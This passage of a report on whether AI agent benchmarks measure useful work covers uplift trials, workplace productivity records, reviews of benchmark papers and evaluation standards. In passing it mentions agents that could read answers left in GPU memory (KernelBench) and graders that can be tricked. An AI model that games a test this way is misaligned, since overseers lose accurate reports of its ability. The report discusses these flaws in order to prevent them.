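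People who extrapolated the trend have tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, already more than the long-run trend implied. By March Cotra thought this much too conservative. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

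### From checkable work to work that needs judgement

The same update included tasks with no automatic check, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

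Developers' use of reinforcement learning may explain the gap. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It suits code and mathematics because a program can check the answer immediately. The value of a new research direction may not be clear for months, and experts may never agree on it. Gains from this training might therefore be largest on the tasks that benchmarks can check.

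But two tasks are little evidence of a general weakness in judgement. A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress, since designs could improve a lot before the first one passes. If METR's staff had judged 20 designs and rejected them all, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. To interpret the result, a reader would also want to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would reject.

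The larger uncertainty is how fast agents are improving at tasks that need judgement. Suppose they can now do checkable tasks of 40 hours, but only one-hour tasks that need judgement. If the shorter horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours in just under two years. If it doubles once a year, it will take more than five. A single round of results can show the size of the gap but not how fast it is closing. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons differed, which makes the faster scenario more believable. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

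A benchmark score on checkable work, or its rate of improvement, may not apply to the rest of a job. The benchmark's owner can test the link by having experts judge uncheckable work from several generations of models, without knowing which model did what. If experts accept 10%, 20% and 30% of the work from models that pass 50%, 60% and 70% of the checkable tasks, the owner could forecast that they will accept 40% from the next model that passes 80%. The owner would publish this forecast before any expert sees that model's work. One correct forecast wouldn't prove much, since a link can hold for some models and fail for the next, as it did with the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index.

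## Trials and workplace records of people using AI

Experts can accept a piece of AI-written work without knowing how long someone spent preparing it. The most direct way to find out whether an agent saves time overall is to measure people working with and without it. Researchers call the difference in output or speed "uplift".

Uplift is a closer measure of usefulness than the other evidence because it includes the time people spend instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing mistakes. That also makes uplift hard to connect to one benchmark score. Suppose clerks finish their invoices 20% sooner with an agent that scores 70% on the invoice benchmark. The time saved depends on the agent's ability, the clerks' experience, the accounting program and which invoices the clerks handed over. To show that the score is related to the time saved, the benchmark's owner would have to find that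 clerks save less time with an agent that scores 50% and more with one that scores 90%. Most trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show this.

### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR (2026) has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers. In both, developers described each task they planned to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

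The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR calculated that the developers overestimated AI's benefit by an average of 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them about a fifth of their time. The effect also varied widely. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and found the data compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

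The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. A negative number in this table means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
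| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so these figures alone leave open that AI might have made no difference. But METR thinks they probably understate AI's benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any issue that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

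Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, saving 20% overall. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will find a saving of 5%, even if METR randomly assigns those tasks with great care.

The study had other problems. METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn the study down. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could hardly say how long a single task had taken.

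TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this bias in the data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. When TFD assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the estimate rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Nobody can recover the missing tasks from the data, but this result suggests that the bias could be bigger than the measured effect.

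Even a perfect measurement of speed could exaggerate the benefit. A developer who finishes a 20-hour task in two hours has saved 18 hours only if the task was worth 20 hours. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard that they would never have built by hand. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

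The two trials are at most a hint that a benchmark measures useful work. Benchmark scores rose between early and late 2025, and the ten developers who took part in both trials seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it. But the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the models, and the result would equally support any benchmark whose scores rose over that period.

### Giving people a newer or an older model

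*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November 2026 pilot in which METR gave everyone AI and varied only the model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in its full eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

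This design, which gives two groups different models, suits benchmark validation much better than the earlier trials did, because people mostly use benchmark scores to choose between models. Everyone has AI, so fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part, and participants can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. The benchmark's owner can compare the difference in the groups' results directly with the difference in the two models' scores.

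The pilot can't validate any benchmark, though, because it compared only two models. A benchmark that ranks Fable 5 above Opus 4.6 matches the pilot's result, but a random ranking would do so half the time. With five models that really differ, a random ranking would match the order of the field results only once in 120 tries. The pilot also shows little about work that needs judgement, because a computer could check the result of its task.

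The 1.8 speed-up also depends on how quickly results improve over the eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group made most of its progress in the first four hours, a slightly better model could reach the same point in half the time. The speed-up would be real, but the final scripts might run at nearly the same speed. An owner who copies the design should report the quality of the work at several points during the task, as well as the time saved. METR released the pilot as a research note, a format for early findings that get less review than its research posts.

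### When developers lost the better model

A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied their output. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, merge rates barely changed. Five upgrades to newer models during 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work. Starting to use a coding agent made far more difference than which model it ran on.

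Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as Opus 4.8. If a difference that large has no visible effect on merged code, a company has good reason to doubt that a few more points on the benchmark are worth paying for.

The better model may still have been more useful despite this result. Merged work also depends on reviewers, and if they were already the bottleneck, writing changes faster would only have lengthened the queue. Developers may have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 came back, or spent longer on each change to get the same number merged. Unlike METR's pilot, the study didn't record how many hours people needed for a fixed piece of work, and nobody assigned the models at random. The two results are compatible if a better model saves effort without increasing the number of merged changes.

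### A company that doubled its pull requests

Workplace records cover far more people and tasks than trials do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

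The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, because other things changed at the company during those months. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change among other developers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while developers who still don't use it go from 20 to 24. The first developer's output is multiplied by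 1.5 and the others' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is to multiply output by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

This method's main estimate is that, at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been without it. That is much less than the doubling in the raw numbers. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, estimate the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

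The heaviest AI users produced about three times as much as before, while light users produced no more than before. Because no one assigned AI to developers at random, AI may have made the heavy users more productive, or people with a lot to ship may have used AI more.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring because a large increase in bad code should have raised it. But code review had become weaker. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The reversal rate also counts only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Problems with code that works but is hard to maintain wouldn't show up for years.

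These records are even less informative about benchmark scores. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and two of them scored much higher than earlier models on programming benchmarks. AI users gained no more than non-users after any of the releases. That seems to agree with Hua's result, but the evidence is weak. The company's logs didn't record which model each developer used, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, which left few for comparison.

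### From code written to work worth having

More pull requests do not necessarily benefit anyone outside the company. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The difference between 180% and 30% could mean that most of the extra code was of little use, that testing, design decisions and approval took as long as before, or that each release contained more improvements. A count of releases can't show which explanation is right. Downloads are closer to what users want, but they depend on how many people need another app, and a company's internal tools may save a lot of work without anyone downloading them. An owner who compares scores with only one of these measures could therefore reach a different conclusion about the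 benchmark depending on which one they chose.

Epoch AI took the merged changes of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. No one can do that much in a day without AI, so AI must have contributed if the estimates are roughly right. However, the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler.

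Other records measure how often agents succeed, not how much people produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished, without human intervention, the tasks researchers delegated to them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

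These tasks have an advantage over any benchmark's because people wanted the results. But researchers chose what to delegate, and their choices changed over the year. Suppose a fifth of their tasks are checks on training runs, with a 79% success rate, and the rest are inference coding, with a 25% success rate. The overall rate is about 36%. If researchers learn to delegate better and checks become two fifths of the total, the overall rate rises to about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better delegation could both explain OpenAI's figures. Some researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", so completed tasks weren't always useful.

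OpenAI could separate the two causes by keeping a sample of the March tasks and giving them to the October agents. The sample would serve as a small private benchmark of real work, and OpenAI could check whether scores on public benchmarks had risen along with scores on this one.

### How often an agent must succeed to save time

As with the invoices, a success rate like 46% makes delegating worthwhile only if checking is quick enough.

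Take a job that someone can do by hand in 30 minutes. An agent tries it first, and the person needs 10 minutes to check the attempt. If it is wrong, they start again and do the job by hand. The average time per job is then

average time = checking time + share of attempts that fail × time by hand

With an agent that succeeds 55% of the time, the average job takes the person 10 + 0.45 × 30, or 23.5 minutes, which saves 6.5 minutes. With an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, it takes 10 + 0.70 × 30, or 31 minutes, so the person would be faster without the agent. The break-even point is a success rate of one third, where the agent's successes save as much time as the checking takes.

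The gap between 55% and 30% is about as large as the one METR found between code that passed its tests and code that maintainers would merge. If a benchmark reports 55% but only 30% of the work is acceptable, a manager who relies on the benchmark would expect to save time but would lose a little.

An agent is worth using on a job if checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. For a three-hour research task, the limit is about 83 minutes at OpenAI's overall success rate of 46%, 2 hours 22 minutes at 79%, and 45 minutes at 25%. Checking a training run may take only a few minutes, while understanding several hundred lines of unfamiliar code could easily take more than 45, so the tasks where agents fail most often may also be those where each failure wastes the most time.

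This calculation overstates the average time if the person can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If repairs to the 30-minute job take 15 minutes on average, the agent that succeeds 30% of the time brings the average down to 20.5 minutes. Two agents with the same pass rate can require very different repair times if one leaves out a total and the other misunderstands the whole request. A benchmark that records only passes and failures gives both agents the same score.

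The calculation also assumes that the person catches every error. Suppose they miss one wrong attempt in five, and each missed error later costs two hours to put right:

| Agent's success rate | All errors caught | One in five missed, before later costs | One in five missed, with later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23.5 minutes | 20.8 minutes | 31.6 minutes |
| 30% | 31 minutes | 26.8 minutes | 43.6 minutes |

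When people miss an agent's errors, the work looks faster because nobody redoes a job they believe is right. A trial that stopped timing when the person handed in the work would record 26.8 minutes for the weaker agent, and the agent would appear to save time. The full time, including rework, is 43.6 minutes, and a different department may have to do that rework several months later.

A fair comparison also has to include the mistakes people make when they work by hand. If one handmade job in 20 contains an error that also adds two hours, working by hand takes an average of 36 minutes. The stronger agent is then slightly faster again, at about 34 minutes, which includes the mistakes people make when they redo its failures. Small differences in error rates can therefore decide whether an agent is useful, and most trials and company records measure those rates badly or not at all.

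### Scores and field results for the same models

To connect a benchmark to usefulness, an owner needs scores and field results for several models on the same kind of work. The owner of the invoice benchmark could recruit 20 clerks for five days and choose five models with different scores. Each clerk would use a different model every day, in random order, on a fresh batch of real invoices. Because every clerk tries every model, a fast clerk can't make one model look better. The owner would record the minutes spent on each invoice, including time for checking and corrections, and have accountants check a sample of the finished entries for errors the clerks missed.

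Benchmark scores can be used to predict how much time an agent should save. Suppose an invoice takes six minutes by hand and two minutes to check, and clerks redo by hand any that the agent gets wrong. An agent that gets 70% right should save 2.2 minutes per invoice, and one that gets 90% right should save 3.4. If clerks save 2.2 minutes with both, the extra 20 points on the benchmark aren't helping them. Perhaps the better agent does well on invoices that this office never receives, or clerks take longer than two minutes to check its work because they don't trust it yet. A longer trial could test the second explanation, since checking should get faster as clerks learn where the agent is dependable.

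The field measure also has to distinguish between models. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That result is useful when deciding whether to replace staff, but if it records only that all six failed, it can't show whether the index ranks them in the right order. Recording how many minutes an employee needed to bring each model's work up to standard would show differences between them.

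Many academic teams can't afford a hundred days of clerks' time, but they could run the study with companies that use agents, which already collect much of the data it needs. When a new model comes out, a company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its staff for a month before everyone else gets it, and log which model produced each piece of work. The benchmark's owner would then only have to run the same model versions on the benchmark, with a harness as close as possible to the one the staff used. The company that He and colleagues studied had 28 months of detailed records, which would have been far better evidence about benchmarks if it had also logged model versions and staggered a few releases.

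## What benchmark owners report and what standards ask of them

Most owners publish their evidence in the paper or web page that introduces the benchmark. Readers usually have little else to help them interpret a score, so several researchers have examined what these documents contain.

### What 445 benchmark papers contain

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. After a keyword search and a first screening by an AI model, 29 experts read the remaining papers and recorded for each what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and how its owner supported the claims.

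Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether a difference between models was due to chance.

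Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its owner said it did. The reviewers accepted quite weak evidence, including an owner's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. About a third of the papers compared models with people, and slightly fewer compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

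These percentages are rough. A second review of 46 papers agreed only moderately with the first, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, the two reviews would give the same answer about 76% of the time. Disagreement of that size could easily change the 53.4% by several points, but it can't account for the general lack of statistics.

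Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review, each with a short checklist. An owner should:

- define what the benchmark measures and state what it leaves out
- keep unrelated difficulties, such as a strict output format, from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
- explain the limits of any reused data
- test for contamination and hold some tasks back
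- report uncertainty
- study the errors models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid

Following the advice on errors takes little effort and can reveal a lot. If an invoice agent fails mostly because it writes dates in the wrong format, the owner learns that the score depends partly on date formats.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but find it less clear that it measures "logical reasoning". They want owners to publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every item they skipped.

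Their sample ends in 2024 and contains no benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including several that buyers now see most often. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluations between January 2022 and August 2026, and found a growing emphasis on action, interaction and professional work. The percentages for today's agent benchmarks could therefore be better or worse.

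### Benchmarks in the newest model reports

Berndt and colleagues took their nine coding benchmarks from the reports on three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The blog post introducing one of the benchmarks, FrontierSWE, contained too little information to analyse. Of the other eight, only the owners of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated what ability they meant to measure. For the remaining six, one of the researchers had to infer it from the tasks.

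Seven of the eight benchmarks use a pass rate. Berndt and colleagues object to treating a pass rate as a measure of software engineering in general, because writing code that passes tests is only one part of the job. An agent that writes such code well may still be bad at understanding what a customer wants, designing a system or reviewing someone else's code.

They also checked what owners record about each task, this time for seven benchmarks. Six record which project a task comes from and four record the programming language, but only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench gives an estimate of how long an expert would need, and SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Without such information, a buyer can't tell whether an agent that passes 60% of tasks fails mainly on the long ones, which matters if the buyer's own tasks are nearly all short.

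Running costs are even harder to find. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks for how fully they described their evaluations. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the question-and-answer papers averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass. A second reader might have scored the papers differently, but the first is unlikely to have missed cost figures in all eight.

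Reviews like these show what owners report, but not whether their benchmarks are valid. The owner of an invoice benchmark might have had accountants re-mark every attempt and never mentioned it. Another owner might define bookkeeping clearly and report margins of error, yet use a grader that passes an agent that does nothing. Berndt and colleagues say that they identified possible threats to validity but did not establish that any benchmark is invalid, and that they didn't systematically audit how owners had validated their work. Still, readers can't check a claim when the documents leave out the evidence for it, which is reason enough to ask the owner for more.

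### What checklists and standards require

Zhu and colleagues wrote the most detailed checklist for agent benchmarks. They say owners should specify the versions of the tools, clear away anything left from earlier attempts and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. KernelBench, for example, left correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them. Ideally, owners should also supply a program that solves each task. If an AI model does the grading, the owner needs evidence that its grades are accurate, consistent and in agreement with people's. The checklist also covers reporting, and all ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed fell short on that part. It includes guidance on interpreting and reporting scores when an owner can't fully meet a criterion.

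The items on tasks and graders concern sound construction, and an owner could satisfy all of them with tasks that nobody needs done. One item is to freeze the environment at release and avoid websites that keep changing. This makes scores comparable but the benchmark slightly less realistic, because the software people use at work, such as a clerk's accounting program, gets updated.

The Empirical Standards of ACM SIGSOFT, a professional group for software engineering researchers, require less. According to Berndt and colleagues, a new benchmark must specify the quality it measures, the metrics, the measurement procedure and the sample of tasks. The invoice benchmark's owner could cover all four in a paragraph. Even so, most of the coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues analysed do not explicitly state what quality they measure.

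*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) describes a method for building benchmarks, from design to quality checks. Steunebrink argues that tasks should have genuine business value, that experts in the field should write or specify them, and that results should show where an agent fails as well as its average score. Owners should also pilot their graders against human judges and submit control answers whose correct grade they know. Choosing tasks this way makes them more likely to matter to someone, but it doesn't measure whether anybody benefits. Steunebrink also wants tasks that are difficult for the best current models, and an owner who selects for difficulty can't treat the pass rate as the share of ordinary work an agent can do.

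NIST, the US standards agency, addresses the people who run benchmarks more than those who build them. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that covers how to define an objective, choose and run a benchmark, and analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy isn't enough as an objective and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate one. A buyer who follows the draft should at least notice when a benchmark doesn't measure what they need to know, but they would still lack that evidence.

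A companion report, AI 800-3, covers generalizing from these tasks to similar ones. NIST uses a statistical model that can estimate the difficulty of each question and each AI model's accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark is meant to represent. It tested this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, none of them for agents. An owner can use the method to estimate how much a score might vary because of which questions were sampled, but not to find out whether the sample left out a kind of task, such as those with photographed invoices.

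There is also international guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in countries including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed this guidance, its first, in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes how to build evaluations, how to interpret results, and the particular problems of testing agents, which are most of what an owner of an agent benchmark would want to know.

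None of these documents requires owners to measure whether higher scores go with more useful work. Bean and colleagues come fairly close, since their checklist includes justifying a benchmark's relevance with real-world applications, but a good written argument would satisfy that item. Guidance on measuring benefits may be coming. In November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and it is accepting comments until February 22.

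Nobody enforces these standards on benchmark owners. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and the checklists are recommendations. Conference reviewers could insist on the SIGSOFT standard, but three of the nine benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues studied came out as preprints or blog posts, which don't go through peer review. The strongest pressure comes from laboratories that stop using a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

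### From claim to minimum evidence

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence in earlier sections, and no standards body has adopted it. The last column lists evidence that people often offer instead.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes these tasks | Model version, harness, settings and running cost; several runs and the spread between them; a re-marked sample of passes and failures | One pass rate from one run |
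| It does this kind of work | All of the above, plus a defined population of tasks, a random sample from it, a list of exclusions, results by type of task, and some tasks that developers have never seen | A very large number of tasks |
| People who need the output would accept it | Those people's verdicts on the agent's work, with professionals' work and deliberately flawed work mixed in and the sources hidden | An AI judge tested only on older models |
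| It saves time or money in use | A randomised comparison on real work, with several models whose scores differ, that counts instructions, checking, corrections, running costs and missed errors | Users' own estimates, or counts of output |
| The score keeps its meaning for new models | Scores and real outcomes for several different models, then a correct forecast for the next ones, published in advance | Correlation with other benchmarks |

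Some recent owners already supply much of the evidence in the first row. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tests seven models on 100 programming tasks, with five runs per model on each task. Before release, the owner confirmed that the reference solution earned full marks and that an unchanged project earned none. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify control solutions, which include valid but unusual solutions, lazy ones and ones written to trick it. The two leading models scored 67.3% and 63.7%, a difference that Pigott reports is not statistically significant. The grader has blocking criteria like FrontierCode's, but the owner would need maintainers' verdicts, as in the third row, to claim that maintainers would agree with it.

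Comparisons with real outcomes are rarer. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict what happens when a company changes something. Its owners compared how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on 33 real changes. They had disguised these changes, partly by altering the numbers, to make models less likely to recognise them. They had decided beforehand that the rankings would count as agreeing if the rank correlation was at least 0.6 and the lower end of its 95% interval was above zero. The correlation was 0.92, and the lower end was 0.50. When they left out the changes from one US bank, the correlation fell to 0.73, above the minimum of 0.4 they had set for that check.

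Fixing thresholds in advance is good practice because almost any positive correlation can look encouraging afterwards. The protection was incomplete here because the owners settled on the set of 33 changes after the benchmark results were available, although they had written the main criteria earlier. They also set a lenient standard for whether the models differed at all on the real changes (p below 0.2, with a result of 0.07). The study is still much better evidence than a correlation with another benchmark. It supports a claim about predicting outcomes, but a trial would be needed to show that managers make better decisions with the predictions.

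### A validity statement for the invoice benchmark

An owner could put the whole case on one page. The following example, for the invoice benchmark, uses only invented figures.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | The score estimates the share of typed supplier invoices at small European firms that an agent enters or flags correctly. |
| Population sampled | Twelve firms in three countries supplied all 12,000 invoices they received from January to June 2026. After exclusions, 9,400 remained. The owner drew 160 simple and 40 disputed ones at random, matching the mix in the 9,400. "Disputed" means that an amount, quantity or supplier detail differs from the purchase order. |
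| Exclusions | The owner removed 2,100 photographed or handwritten invoices and 500 whose correct entry the firms' records did not settle. Together these make up 22% of the invoices received. Nobody has tested agents on them. |
| Grader error | Accountants re-marked all 200 attempts by an agent that had scored 70%. They rejected 12 of its 140 passes (9%, interval 5% to 14%) and accepted 5 of its 60 failures (8%, interval 4% to 18%). The corrected score is 66.5%. |
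| Expert acceptance | Pairs of accountants from other firms judged 100 of the agent's results, 50 results from experienced clerks and 20 with planted errors, without knowing which were which. Both accountants accepted 61%, 92% and 15% of these, respectively. |
| Field evidence | None. Nobody has measured whether clerks save more time with agents that score higher. |
| Claims not supported | An agent can replace a clerk or save a firm money. It can handle photographed invoices or release payments. One agent is better than another when their scores differ by only a few points. |
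| Re-examination | By June 30, 2027, or as soon as an agent scores 90%. The owner will re-mark 60 attempts by the best new agent and test it on 50 unpublished invoices. |

The line on grader error covers both passes and failures and gives an interval for each. Dong and colleagues also gave intervals, and said they could not estimate false passes from their audit of failures. An owner who has audited only passes or only failures should also say so.

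The acceptance figures need the same correction as a grader's pass rate. If all the clerks' results were sound, the accountants accept 92% of good work and 15% of bad work, so about 60% of the agent's results are good. But the 15% comes from 3 of 20 planted errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The share of good results would be 64% at the low end of that range and 45% at the high end. The owner of this imaginary benchmark should have planted more errors, since they are the easiest items in the study to produce and can be made by changing a digit in a bank account number.

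The re-examination date is needed because defects can remain after a careful release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench report that it still needed audits and repairs after extensive checks before release. They draw on users' reports and public records of attempts, use AI agents to sort suspected defects, and have people make the final decisions. The repairs also need checking. The trigger is set at 90% because grading errors can account for a large share of recorded failures once agents score that high.

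### Cost, secrecy and delay

The cost of such statements, which is the usual complaint about them, varies widely by line. Several lines of the example cost almost nothing, because the owner already knows which invoices were left out and which claims nobody has tested. At ten minutes per judgement, re-marking the 200 attempts takes about 33 hours and the acceptance study about 57. At €60 an hour, the two together cost roughly €5,400, which a small academic team might find painful but could probably include in a grant. A field trial costs far more, so it is sensible to stage the claims. An owner can publish with evidence for the first row of the table, mark the others as untested, and add to the statement when someone pays for the next study.

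Companies that build their own products are in a better position because they can test them on users. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that product teams keep their benchmarks small because curation is expensive, and always run an A/B test before launch, giving different versions to different groups of users. The owner of a public benchmark could ask these companies to let it compare the benchmark's scores with their test results.

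Automation can reduce the cost of building benchmarks. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that builds benchmarks from the company's own code changes, with people checking at certain points. The agent runs models of known relative strength on each candidate benchmark and repairs the candidate until it passes a set of quality checks. The checks caught a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders. When the researchers shuffled the models' labels so that no true ranking existed, at most 1.4% of simulated candidates passed.

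Shahidi and colleagues call these checks necessary but not sufficient. The checks rely on a ranking of models that the company already believes, so a benchmark might fail them for correctly showing that a generally weaker model is better at one team's code. The method is good at finding broken benchmarks, but it can't independently confirm that the stronger model is more useful to that team.

Secrecy is a more awkward objection, because publishing the tasks invites contamination, while private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise or build on, as Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) separates openness about the tasks from openness about the procedure. In its model, a benchmark's validity changes over time like this:

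validity next period = (1 − share lost) × validity now + renewal

A benchmark loses validity faster if its owner publishes the tasks, because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedure helps renew it, because outsiders can then hold the owner to account. If a benchmark lost 40% of its validity each year and new tasks restored 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would settle at 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or half its possible validity. Those numbers are made up, and validity isn't really a single quantity, but it is useful to distinguish loss from renewal. An owner can keep the live tasks private, as the example statement does by not revealing any invoices, and still publish who runs the benchmark, how they produce tasks and choose evaluators, how they test for contamination, and when they retire old tasks.

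Owners can also release part of the benchmark. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, with their graders, and held back the rest. Outsiders can inspect the published tasks for faults. If later models improve much more on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely cause. But with only 24 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so only a large difference would be detectable.

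An outside auditor can examine the part of a benchmark that is hidden from the public. The owner shouldn't choose which attempts the auditor sees, and the auditor should be free to publish a bad result. Otherwise, the audit will reassure people more than it should. Public bodies could do some of this work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that grades models on data it keeps private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will first cover models that interpret images as well as text. It would not cover an invoice agent at first.

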